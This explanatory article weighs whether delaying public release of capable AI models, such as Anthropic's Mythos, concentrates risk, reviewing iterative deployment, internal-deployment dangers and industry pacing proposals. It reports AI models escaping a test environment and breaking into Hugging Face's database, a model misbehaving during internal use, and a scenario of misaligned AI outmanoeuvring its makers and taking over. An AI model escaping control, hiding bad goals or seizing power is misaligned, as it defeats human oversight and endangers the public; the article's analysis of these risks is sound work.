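# Whether delaying the release of a capable AI system can increase risk

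## What the claim says and what it assumes

AI companies usually release their models to the public soon after finishing them. Occasionally, a company judges a finished model too dangerous to release and withholds it, reasoning that people cannot misuse a model they cannot access. Some researchers think this can backfire, because the company keeps building stronger models while outsiders get no chance to adapt. When the company finally releases one, the public gets a far more capable system all at once.

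The question became a public dispute in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and carry out tasks on a computer) from the American company Anthropic. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and largely for that reason Anthropic offered it only to a few partner organisations for defensive work (*System Card*, 2026). Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). The June 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* objected more carefully, tentatively arguing that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. It also raised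 the concern that well-meant delays widen the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that everyone else has. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that by November staff at both companies were debating whether to release their most capable models at all or reserve them for internal use.

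The claim is that if a developer withholds a model while continuing to develop stronger ones, the developer's eventual release will be a larger step, and that one large step carries more risk than the several small steps it replaces. The size of a step is how much more capable a new release is than what the public could already use. Both routes deliver the same advance. Someone can accept the claim and still want a particular model withheld, because releasing that model today might be worse than either route.

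### The stages of a model's life

A developer first trains a model on a vast mixture of text and other data (pre-training), then shapes it into an assistant that behaves as intended (post-training). Testing begins before training ends, using snapshots of the model, and outside groups, including government bodies, run their own tests. Some of these tests use versions without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of a released model, such as refusal training, classifiers that catch misuse, and monitoring.

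Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, including to build later models. The developer may then give limited access to chosen outsiders. Public release makes the model available to the general public through a product such as a chatbot, a programming interface that lets other software call the model, or open weights, which are the model's numerical parameters published for anyone to download. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has argued, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that developers who publish weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. Publishing weights cannot be undone, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict or end access.

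Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of its Mythos model for 24 hours before opening an early version to staff on 24 February 2026, and it announced access for partners on 7 April. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, with safeguards that block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, where a weaker model usually replies instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The public therefore waited fifteen weeks longer than Anthropic's staff for a model of this class, and did not get all of its abilities. The order of these stages is not fixed. A footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes that developers whose models can nearly or fully automate AI research should release them publicly before using them for that research.

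A company or a government can hold up a model at any of these points, and news reports tend to call all of it delay. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and, the following week, postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which already existed. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 under which federal agencies screen selected models for up to 30 days before release. The claim concerns only withholding public release of a model that is ready for use. Postponing training or internal use has different effects.

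In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps, by model size, users, functions or safeguards, and decides at each step whether to go further. For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later held back, broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Iterative deployment is a policy of releasing successive models as they improve and using what the developer learns from each to make the next safer.

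The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model available to the public. The gap persists from day to day. A step in public capability happens only at a release, and it equals the gap just before the release if the developer releases its best internal model. Estimates of the gap are rough. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) offers a guess of three to nine months between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and that it had no plans to release. A wide gap, like idle computing power, is a form of overhang, meaning unused potential that someone can turn into a sudden advance.

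### Four ways a delay might backfire

People who warn against delay often have different dangers in mind, and run them together.

One way a delay can increase risk is by making the eventual release a larger step in capability. Attackers then gain many new abilities in the same week, and schools, employers, regulators and security teams have to adjust to all of them at once.

Delaying release also delays learning about the system, because use reveals things that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the review before Mythos's internal deployment lasted a day, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use by staff. If a few hundred engineers can find what a test missed, millions of users may find more. The public also learns later what the technology can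 do.

A strong model can also be dangerous while a company uses it internally, out of public view. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists model theft and catastrophic internal misuse among the dangers that tests before release do little to prevent. Models can also cause trouble without a thief or a malicious employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a stronger unreleased model escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The main worry in *Beware delaying public deployment* is that a hidden model will help build its successors. If it has bad goals and takes over the research, it can pass those goals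 on, and by the time anyone considers a public release it is too late to intervene. Public release would let outsiders see what sort of system the company is relying on, although internal use would continue.

The remaining danger comes from competition. A company that delays a release may let less careful rivals take the lead, or may lose ground and later rush out its next model with too little testing. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's safety framework, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved on without strong precautions. That warning is about pausing development, however, and a company that delays only its releases gives up less, because its research continues.

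Only the larger step is concentration of risk in the strict sense. It takes a given advance and packs the danger into fewer and bigger moments. The other three would add risk even if the eventual release were no larger than usual. Model 2 makes the difference plain: if Anthropic never releases it, the public never faces a step from it, and yet every worry about unseen internal use applies. (Concentration of risk is also distinct from concentration of power, the worry that a small group with exclusive use of a very strong model could dominate everyone else. That belongs with unseen internal use.)

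### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point of capability a month, and the best publicly available model starts at zero. The company normally releases its newest model every five months. In month five, a model is ready, but the company considers delaying its release.

| What happens | Month of release | Step for the public |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases on schedule | 5, then 10 | 5 points, then 5 |
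| It delays release by five months, keeps developing and then releases its newest model | 10 | 10 points |
| It postpones development and release alike by five months | 10, then 15 | 5 points, then 5 |
| It delays release by five months and keeps developing, but releases the older model first | 10, then 15 | 5 points, then 5 |
| It delays and keeps developing, while rivals bring the public to 7 points | 10 | 3 points |

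Postponing development and release by the same amount leaves the step size unchanged, since the whole series moves five months later. This is why *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment are also slowed. The step size stays the same only if development resumes at its old pace. A company that stockpiles chips during a pause may make up some of the lost months quickly, and then the step grows.

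Releasing the older model first also keeps the step at five points, even though development never stopped. But the company's best model is then always five to ten points ahead of the public's, instead of zero to five. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a similar strategy, in which a developer never advances the public frontier and defenders keep a large advantage, and grants that it might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term. But the strategy would be costly and take discipline, and a developer that lost patience and skipped ahead would cause the jump it was trying to avoid.

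### What the strict claim needs

For a delay to concentrate risk in the strict sense, four things have to hold.

1. Development continues during the delay, and the developer then releases the newer model rather than the one it held back. If the hidden model speeds up the research, the step grows faster than the calendar suggests. Estimates of that effect vary widely: according to a forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, Anthropic employees informally put the speed-up from Mythos at around fourfold, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it at 1.55.
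2. The public frontier stands still. The step is measured from the best model that anyone offers, so a rival's release shrinks it. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* considered it certain that competitors would match Mythos's hacking skills sooner or later.
3. Harm grows more than in proportion to step size. If a step of ten points does exactly twice the harm of a step of five, the public is no worse off with one than with two of the smaller kind.
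4. Nobody uses the time to reduce the danger. If defenders repair the flaws a model can exploit, or the developer builds better safeguards, a larger step may do less harm than a smaller one would have done earlier. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has said that pacing is not a matter of a fixed delay but of "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

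Each of these conditions can be partly met. The claim is weakened but not refuted if the public frontier advances slowly during the delay, or if defenders use only part of the delay. The other three ways a delay can backfire require much less to be true. Unseen internal use is dangerous whether or not harm rises steeply with step size, and lost learning does some harm even when rivals are close behind.

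### Who holds which position

OpenAI has favoured iterative deployment, but said in a 2023 plan, quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, that it would change course if the balance of risks shifted. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying public release while development and internal deployment continue. Anthropic held Mythos back to give defenders a head start. Zvi Mowshowitz defended that decision in *Claude Mythos* (2026), arguing that attackers would otherwise have had the means to break into nearly all software. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, with tests before release as a necessary but lesser part. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, would slow development itself and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according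 to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to develop quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Some of the people who spoke to Mills would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell the public only products built with them, while others would stop training new ones.

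## The case for releasing early and in small steps

OpenAI made the case for early release in its 2023 plan *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It expected to build a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to put these systems into use as it built them, so that people would encounter the technology gradually. It hoped to avoid situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right".

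Real use reveals faults that tests miss, because developers write tests for the failures they can imagine and users do things that developers did not foresee. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said that it did not expect to predict every problem from theory, and so had to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways its tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. But because the model was in internal use, the episode mainly shows the value of watching a model at work, and a company can do some of this without releasing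 anything. The case for public release also depends on outsiders finding faults that staff would not.

People and institutions also adapt only to what they can see. A school cannot rewrite its exams for a chatbot that has not been released. OpenAI argued in the 2023 plan that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks, lets the economy adjust and gives governments time to write rules. Altman put more weight on defence in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that as models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and that if models make it easier to create a pathogen, society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. No company can prepare those defences alone, and Altman acknowledged that the adjustment "requires time".

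The remaining argument is that it is better to make mistakes early, while "the stakes are relatively low", as OpenAI put it in 2023, and apply the lessons to later models. Some releases will go wrong whatever the developer does. A weak model that goes wrong may embarrass its maker or help a few fraudsters, while a very strong one might do irreversible damage. Learning from mistakes works best when the steps are small, because what a company learned from one model probably still applies to the next if the two are very similar. Even so, in 2025 OpenAI described insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

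A developer that withholds a model while building stronger ones loses on all three counts.

### The same method for safety rules

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted companies to release and revise their risk-management practices early. He did not argue that they should release their models early, though the title could give that impression.

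His reasoning starts from how long other industries took to learn to manage risk. Nuclear regulators can quantify the chance of an accident because they deal with a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core. With even a single AI danger, such as help with making biological weapons, nobody can reliably say which parts of the work a model could help with, what sort of person it could help, or how much. Good evidence may not arrive until models clearly pose the danger, and by then the risk may already be significant. Mature methods could take decades to develop.

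Karnofsky therefore favoured rough "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards will follow. He pointed out that Google DeepMind had called its version exploratory, that OpenAI had marked its own "Beta", and that Anthropic had revised its policy after some experience of using it. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

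This helps the case for releasing models only a little, by supporting the general idea that practice can teach faster than theory. A company cannot always undo the effects of a model the way it can replace a clumsy policy a month later. Karnofsky's point about evidence even counts against the hope of learning at low risk. If some dangers can be measured only in models that already pose them, years of experience with weaker models will reveal little about those dangers.

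### The premise that progress is continuous

OpenAI's argument rests on the premise, which it spelled out in 2025, that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the present one. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that could change the world. If AGI arrives in such a jump, a developer can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding its early model GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, replied that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative.

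The case for small steps assumes that capability grows gradually. If a future model is far more capable than its predecessor, the faults that users found in the predecessor may have little to do with the faults of the new model. People will have adapted to the old abilities, and mistakes will go from minor to serious between one release and the next, without warning. The company can't make the change more gradual by releasing intermediate models, because it won't have built any.

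Progress can also be continuous by one measure and uneven by another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an example in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in unseen text, and lower is better. Researchers often quote its logarithm, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's main test set, the company's internal code. The percentages below convert them into a typical value of *p*, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

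| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by about ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that produced new mathematics. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The table exaggerates the effect, because perplexity does not measure what a model gains from later training. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure,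 so nearly all the progress between them came from elsewhere. Even so, a developer can see perplexity improve smoothly and still not know what its next model will be able to do.

Pachocki also doubted that progress would stay smooth. AI systems have begun to contribute to research on pre-training, and he thought it conceivable that as soon as 2027 they would bring a sudden rush of advances there, much as they had just done in mathematics. He expected AI to help with alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. Some of the best evidence against the 2025 premise therefore comes from the company that relied on it, and the premise now looks weaker.

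### Small steps and slow steps

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2023 that OpenAI's arguments may not support what the company was doing, even if progress is continuous. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he wrote that a developer that wants to let society adjust to each system should release one, wait until society has fully adapted and alignment researchers have learned everything they can from it, and only then release the next.

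OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of these. In Alexander's view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do lots of research in secret and then release it all at once. Meanwhile, its work was speeding up the whole field. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected they had overreacted.

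A small calculation can separate the effect of the steps' size from the effect of their speed. Suppose a company's capability again grows by one point a month, and society needs 1.6 months to absorb each point.

- If the company releases a model every five months, each step is five points and takes eight months to absorb. Society has absorbed the first release eight months after it comes out, but needs eleven months for the second, fourteen for the third and seventeen for the fourth, because it is still busy with the earlier ones.
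- If the company releases every eight months and develops at the same pace, each step is eight points and takes almost thirteen months to absorb. Society falls behind just as fast as before.
- If the company slows development so that it gains only five points in eight months, and releases every eight months, society finishes with each model just as the next arrives.

On these assumptions, withholding finished models does not help a society that cannot keep up. Alexander's schedule works only if the company also builds models more slowly.

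The best reply to Alexander is that time will be more valuable later, so developers should hurry now so they can go slowly when it matters. Alexander worked out three versions of this reply himself, without asking OpenAI for its reasons. In the version about racing, if careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can use that lead only once. Two years of studying systems that could invent weapons would be more useful than two more years of studying how to stop chatbots from saying bad things, so the careful developers should keep their lead until the dangerous systems are close.

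Another version of the argument is that fast research now would use up the easy improvements in method, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. That would leave more time between AI that is slightly smarter than people and AI that is vastly smarter. Alexander also considered the argument that a shocking but limited accident would do more good five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and that hurrying now might lengthen the time between the two.

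He was sceptical of all of it. Leads had not lasted. A few months after OpenAI released its language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Most alignment researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing AI. The plan also requires companies that have rushed for years to become highly responsible once the stakes rise.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI did slow down when its models became more dangerous. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models. These pauses fit the reply and count against Alexander's doubt. But OpenAI then cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason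 for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company with a comfortable lead would have had less need for its rivals to adopt the same standards.

Pachocki has since given a different reason for speed in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's site. He wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. In the same passage, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), he warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness".

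Most of these replies defend fast development and have little to do with public release. A developer could protect its lead or use up the easy improvements without releasing anything. Only the argument about a public scare clearly requires people outside the company to see what AI can do. Someone can therefore want companies to release what they build but build it more slowly.

### Releasing in order to learn when to stop

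Mowshowitz, who later defended Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, reviewed OpenAI's 2025 statement in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported iterative deployment for the time being, given proper precautions, but disputed the premise that progress is continuous. He thought several OpenAI models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, were plausible breaks from earlier ones. Future breaks worried him more, because methods that had kept models safe might stop working. He thought it quite likely that this would happen just as failures became far more dangerous, since greater capability can cause both. A developer that had relied on the stakes being low would then lose its safeguards and its margin for error at the same time.

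Mowshowitz therefore wrote that iterative deployment can be great, but only if developers use it in part "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI had described deployment as a source of lessons for making the next system safe. For Mowshowitz, one of those lessons could be that the next system should wait. A developer that never says in advance what would make it stop has not met his condition, however much it learns from its users.

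He also thought that a company that runs a model on its own servers can responsibly move faster than one that publishes the weights, since nobody can recall published weights. If a developer is very unsure whether a model is safe, releasing it is a strange response, especially if the developer can't undo the release.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had also overlooked the indirect effects of releasing a model. He argued that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of use and investment across the industry and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Those effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, and they can leave everyone with less time to adapt. He suspected that OpenAI released models iteratively mainly because it was good business, and that the safety argument happened to support the same approach for now. A commercial motive does not make the safety argument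 wrong, but it makes it harder to trust the company to notice when safety requires a different approach.

### From learning by release to safeguards first

OpenAI's position always had exceptions. The 2023 plan allowed for a change of course, and in 2025 the company said that if a model was too risky for ordinary release, it might limit the model to trusted users or a constrained setting, or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, contained firmer limits by April 2025. OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached the High threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

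In April 2026 Altman still called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, though he expected that developers would sometimes have to solve serious problems before going further. The company's emphasis changed after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable, and it began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

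On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In his November essay on perplexity, he proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until monitoring had reached a concrete milestone.

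Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles, which Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reported in detail. The first is that the industry should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, though it can raise the limit as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

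OpenAI keeps much of its older position. It still wants to build smarter AI and expects it to come in successive levels. Limits that rise as people become more capable also reflect its old concern that society needs time to adapt. But OpenAI no longer considers experience with one system enough to justify moving on to the next. In 2025, a developer was to learn from the current system how to make its successor safe. Now it would also have to show that its safeguards are good enough before going past the threshold. OpenAI is also less reassured by gradual progress. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and a long run of successful small releases would not remove that worry.

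In 2023, Alexander asked developers to wait for both researchers and society. The proposal comes close to meeting the first request, because the first threshold concerns monitoring, which is a problem for researchers. Altman left society's part for later, writing that people would soon have to decide how much smarter than themselves they are comfortable with AI becoming.

The new principles apply to development, so a developer that stops at a threshold and waits does not increase the jump in capability the public faces at the next release. OpenAI can therefore support these limits and still object when a company withholds a finished model but keeps developing new ones.

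It is less clear whether the limits would restrain anyone. Altman and Brockman did not specify a numerical threshold or say who would enforce it, and they accepted that applying the standards would take some judgement. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers do agree on a threshold, and they could start from Pachocki's figures. But the companies' recent conduct partly supports Downes. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

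## The case against delaying public release while development continues

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues that a developer should delay public release only if it also slows development and internal use. The author warns that this view could easily change.

### Why a check at release may come too late

The argument concerns two disasters. In one, a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) takes over the world. In the other, an AI takes over on behalf of one person or a small group. The author describes a cycle that could lead to either:

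1. A company deploys a model internally. Staff use it and it does AI research on its own, but the public has no access.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
4. Otherwise the company uses the successor internally, and the cycle starts again.

The successor's goals depend on the system that did the research in step 2. If a company has handed all its AI research to a model with bad goals, the successors will probably share those goals. A safety check at release, in step 3, would still come before the takeover, but it would have to catch a system more capable than the one that caused the problem.

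The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group. In it, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened.

A company could in theory keep refusing to release such a system, and the author grants that this would help a little, since an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than with public access. But the author expects the refusal to fail. The system may appear safe, so nobody sees a reason to withhold it. It may outmanoeuvre people who want to hold it back. The company or its government may release it anyway, because it is extremely useful and rivals are close. It may also escape, or thieves may steal its weights and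 release it.

These reasons are strong for an AI that can outwit its makers and much weaker for current models. Anthropic withheld Mythos for months without much trouble. The author did not consider Mythos a significant risk of global catastrophe, so the case against delaying its release rests on the harm of a wide gap between internal and public models and on the habit the delay might establish.

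One reader commented that a model in internal use probably poses a much greater risk of takeover than a released one. If so, delaying release does even less to prevent a takeover. But prompt release does not prevent one either, because a company could release every model on the day it was finished and still use a misaligned one to do its research. The argument so far shows that a check at release comes too late, but not that releasing the model helps.

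### What release is supposed to add

The author argues that public release helps mainly by letting more people know what is happening. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerate, while the public uses models that are months behind, and this contributes to the failure to act. Release would also spread strong AI among many people and organisations, making it harder for a few to dominate the rest. Safety researchers outside the company would get better models to study and work with, and the public could use AI to reason and coordinate better. The author guesses that giving access only to selected partners would miss most of these benefits.

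The events of 2026 give this only partial support. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun linked growing public concern to an open letter in July, the attack on Hugging Face, later reports that the attack was much worse than people had thought, and a widely shared post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Existing anger about data centres added to it. None of these was a product release, so people can evidently become alarmed about AI they cannot use if someone tells them about it. But this time they learned about it because an attack hit another company and an employee quit, and the public can't count on either.

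### Different verdicts for different risks

The author judges the effect of delay separately for each kind of risk.

| Risk | Is delaying release good or bad? |
|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Probably bad |
| Extreme concentration of power | Probably bad |
| Catastrophic misuse, near term | Good |
| Catastrophic misuse, medium term | Unclear |
| Catastrophic misuse, long term | Probably bad, but not conclusively |

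In the near term, a delay keeps a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. Over the medium to long term, which by one estimate might be only one to five years in AI, public use would reveal the risks and let a wider range of defenders prepare. In the long term, the worst weapons may be ones that future superintelligences invent. Protection against those would depend much more on whether society had handled the whole transition well than on any particular defence against today's viruses or hacking tools.

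Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. Similar refusals in cybersecurity would hinder defenders more, because they need many of the same answers as attackers.

The verdict on long-term misuse depends heavily on the argument about takeover, because it assumes that superintelligence is coming soon and that a wide internal-public gap makes the transition go worse. For someone who doubts either assumption, only the near and medium term remain, and the author finds nothing there that clearly favours release. The author guesses that release looks good overall on most people's beliefs and values, unless they care only about misuse over the next weeks or months. That seems too confident, because someone who expects slow progress could reach the opposite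 conclusion even if they also care about misuse further ahead.

### What release gives to rivals

The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use the released model to automate their own research and can train their models on its outputs (distillation). Dangerous AI then arrives sooner, and the leading developer has less time to work on safety before competitors catch up.

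The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but does not estimate either. A developer might reduce the drawback by blocking the use of its public model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. However, safety researchers run many of the same kinds of experiments as researchers who make models more capable, so a strict block would also remove some of the intended benefits of release.

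Holding a model back can also make a developer lose its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei said that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Delay gives competitors time to bring out a comparable product first, although release would give them a better research tool. Which effect matters more depends on how much the model helps with AI research, and that help has been growing.

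The author also concedes that delaying release could do good, even if its direct effect was bad, because it might be a step towards delaying internal deployment or development. The author asks people who favor delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

### Rules that apply at release

*Beware delaying public deployment* lists earlier work on the dangers of internal deployment: a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour; another paper from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers; and METR's 2025 warning about theft and misuse of models inside companies. It goes further than METR by treating public release as part of the remedy.

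Apollo Research has since proposed a different remedy. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), Apollo wants the government to quickly learn much more about AI companies through reports on how much of their development work they have automated. These reports would give officials some of the knowledge that release gives everyone, without giving competitors the model.

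Many laws take effect at the point of release, however. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and sets requirements for offering it on the EU market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, has similar requirements. Some people also want to make AI companies liable for substantial harm, which a model in internal use rarely causes directly. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that measures like these give a company reasons to postpone release while it goes on using the model itself. It suggests that they may do more harm than good, but treats this as far from certain.

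Companies' own rules can have the same weakness. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the "frontier compliance framework" the company wrote alongside its main safety policy contained no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### Slowing development and internal use as well

If delaying release alone widens the gap, a developer that wants more time has to slow its own work too. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to do this. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could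 take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believed an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

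Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan to pace frontier AI development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. On ChinaTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan had responded more cautiously in August to the July open letter signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees. They wanted the United States to prepare for a slowdown with measures it would not regret if the risks turned out to be exaggerated, since slower progress could also delay cures for diseases.

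METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On the central estimate, a one-month delay now creates as large a gap between internal and public models as a two-month delay did a year ago.

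On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had slowed down in several ways, each of which affects the gap between internal and public systems differently.

| Measure | What Anthropic slows | Direct effect on the gap |
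|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the next model starts in January instead of November | Development | Narrower than it would have been |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model comes later | Internal use | Narrower while the wait lasts |
| For 14 days, a new frontier model does no research aimed at improving later models | One kind of internal use | None at first, but later models arrive a little later |
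| General release of some frontier models waits | Public release | Wider |

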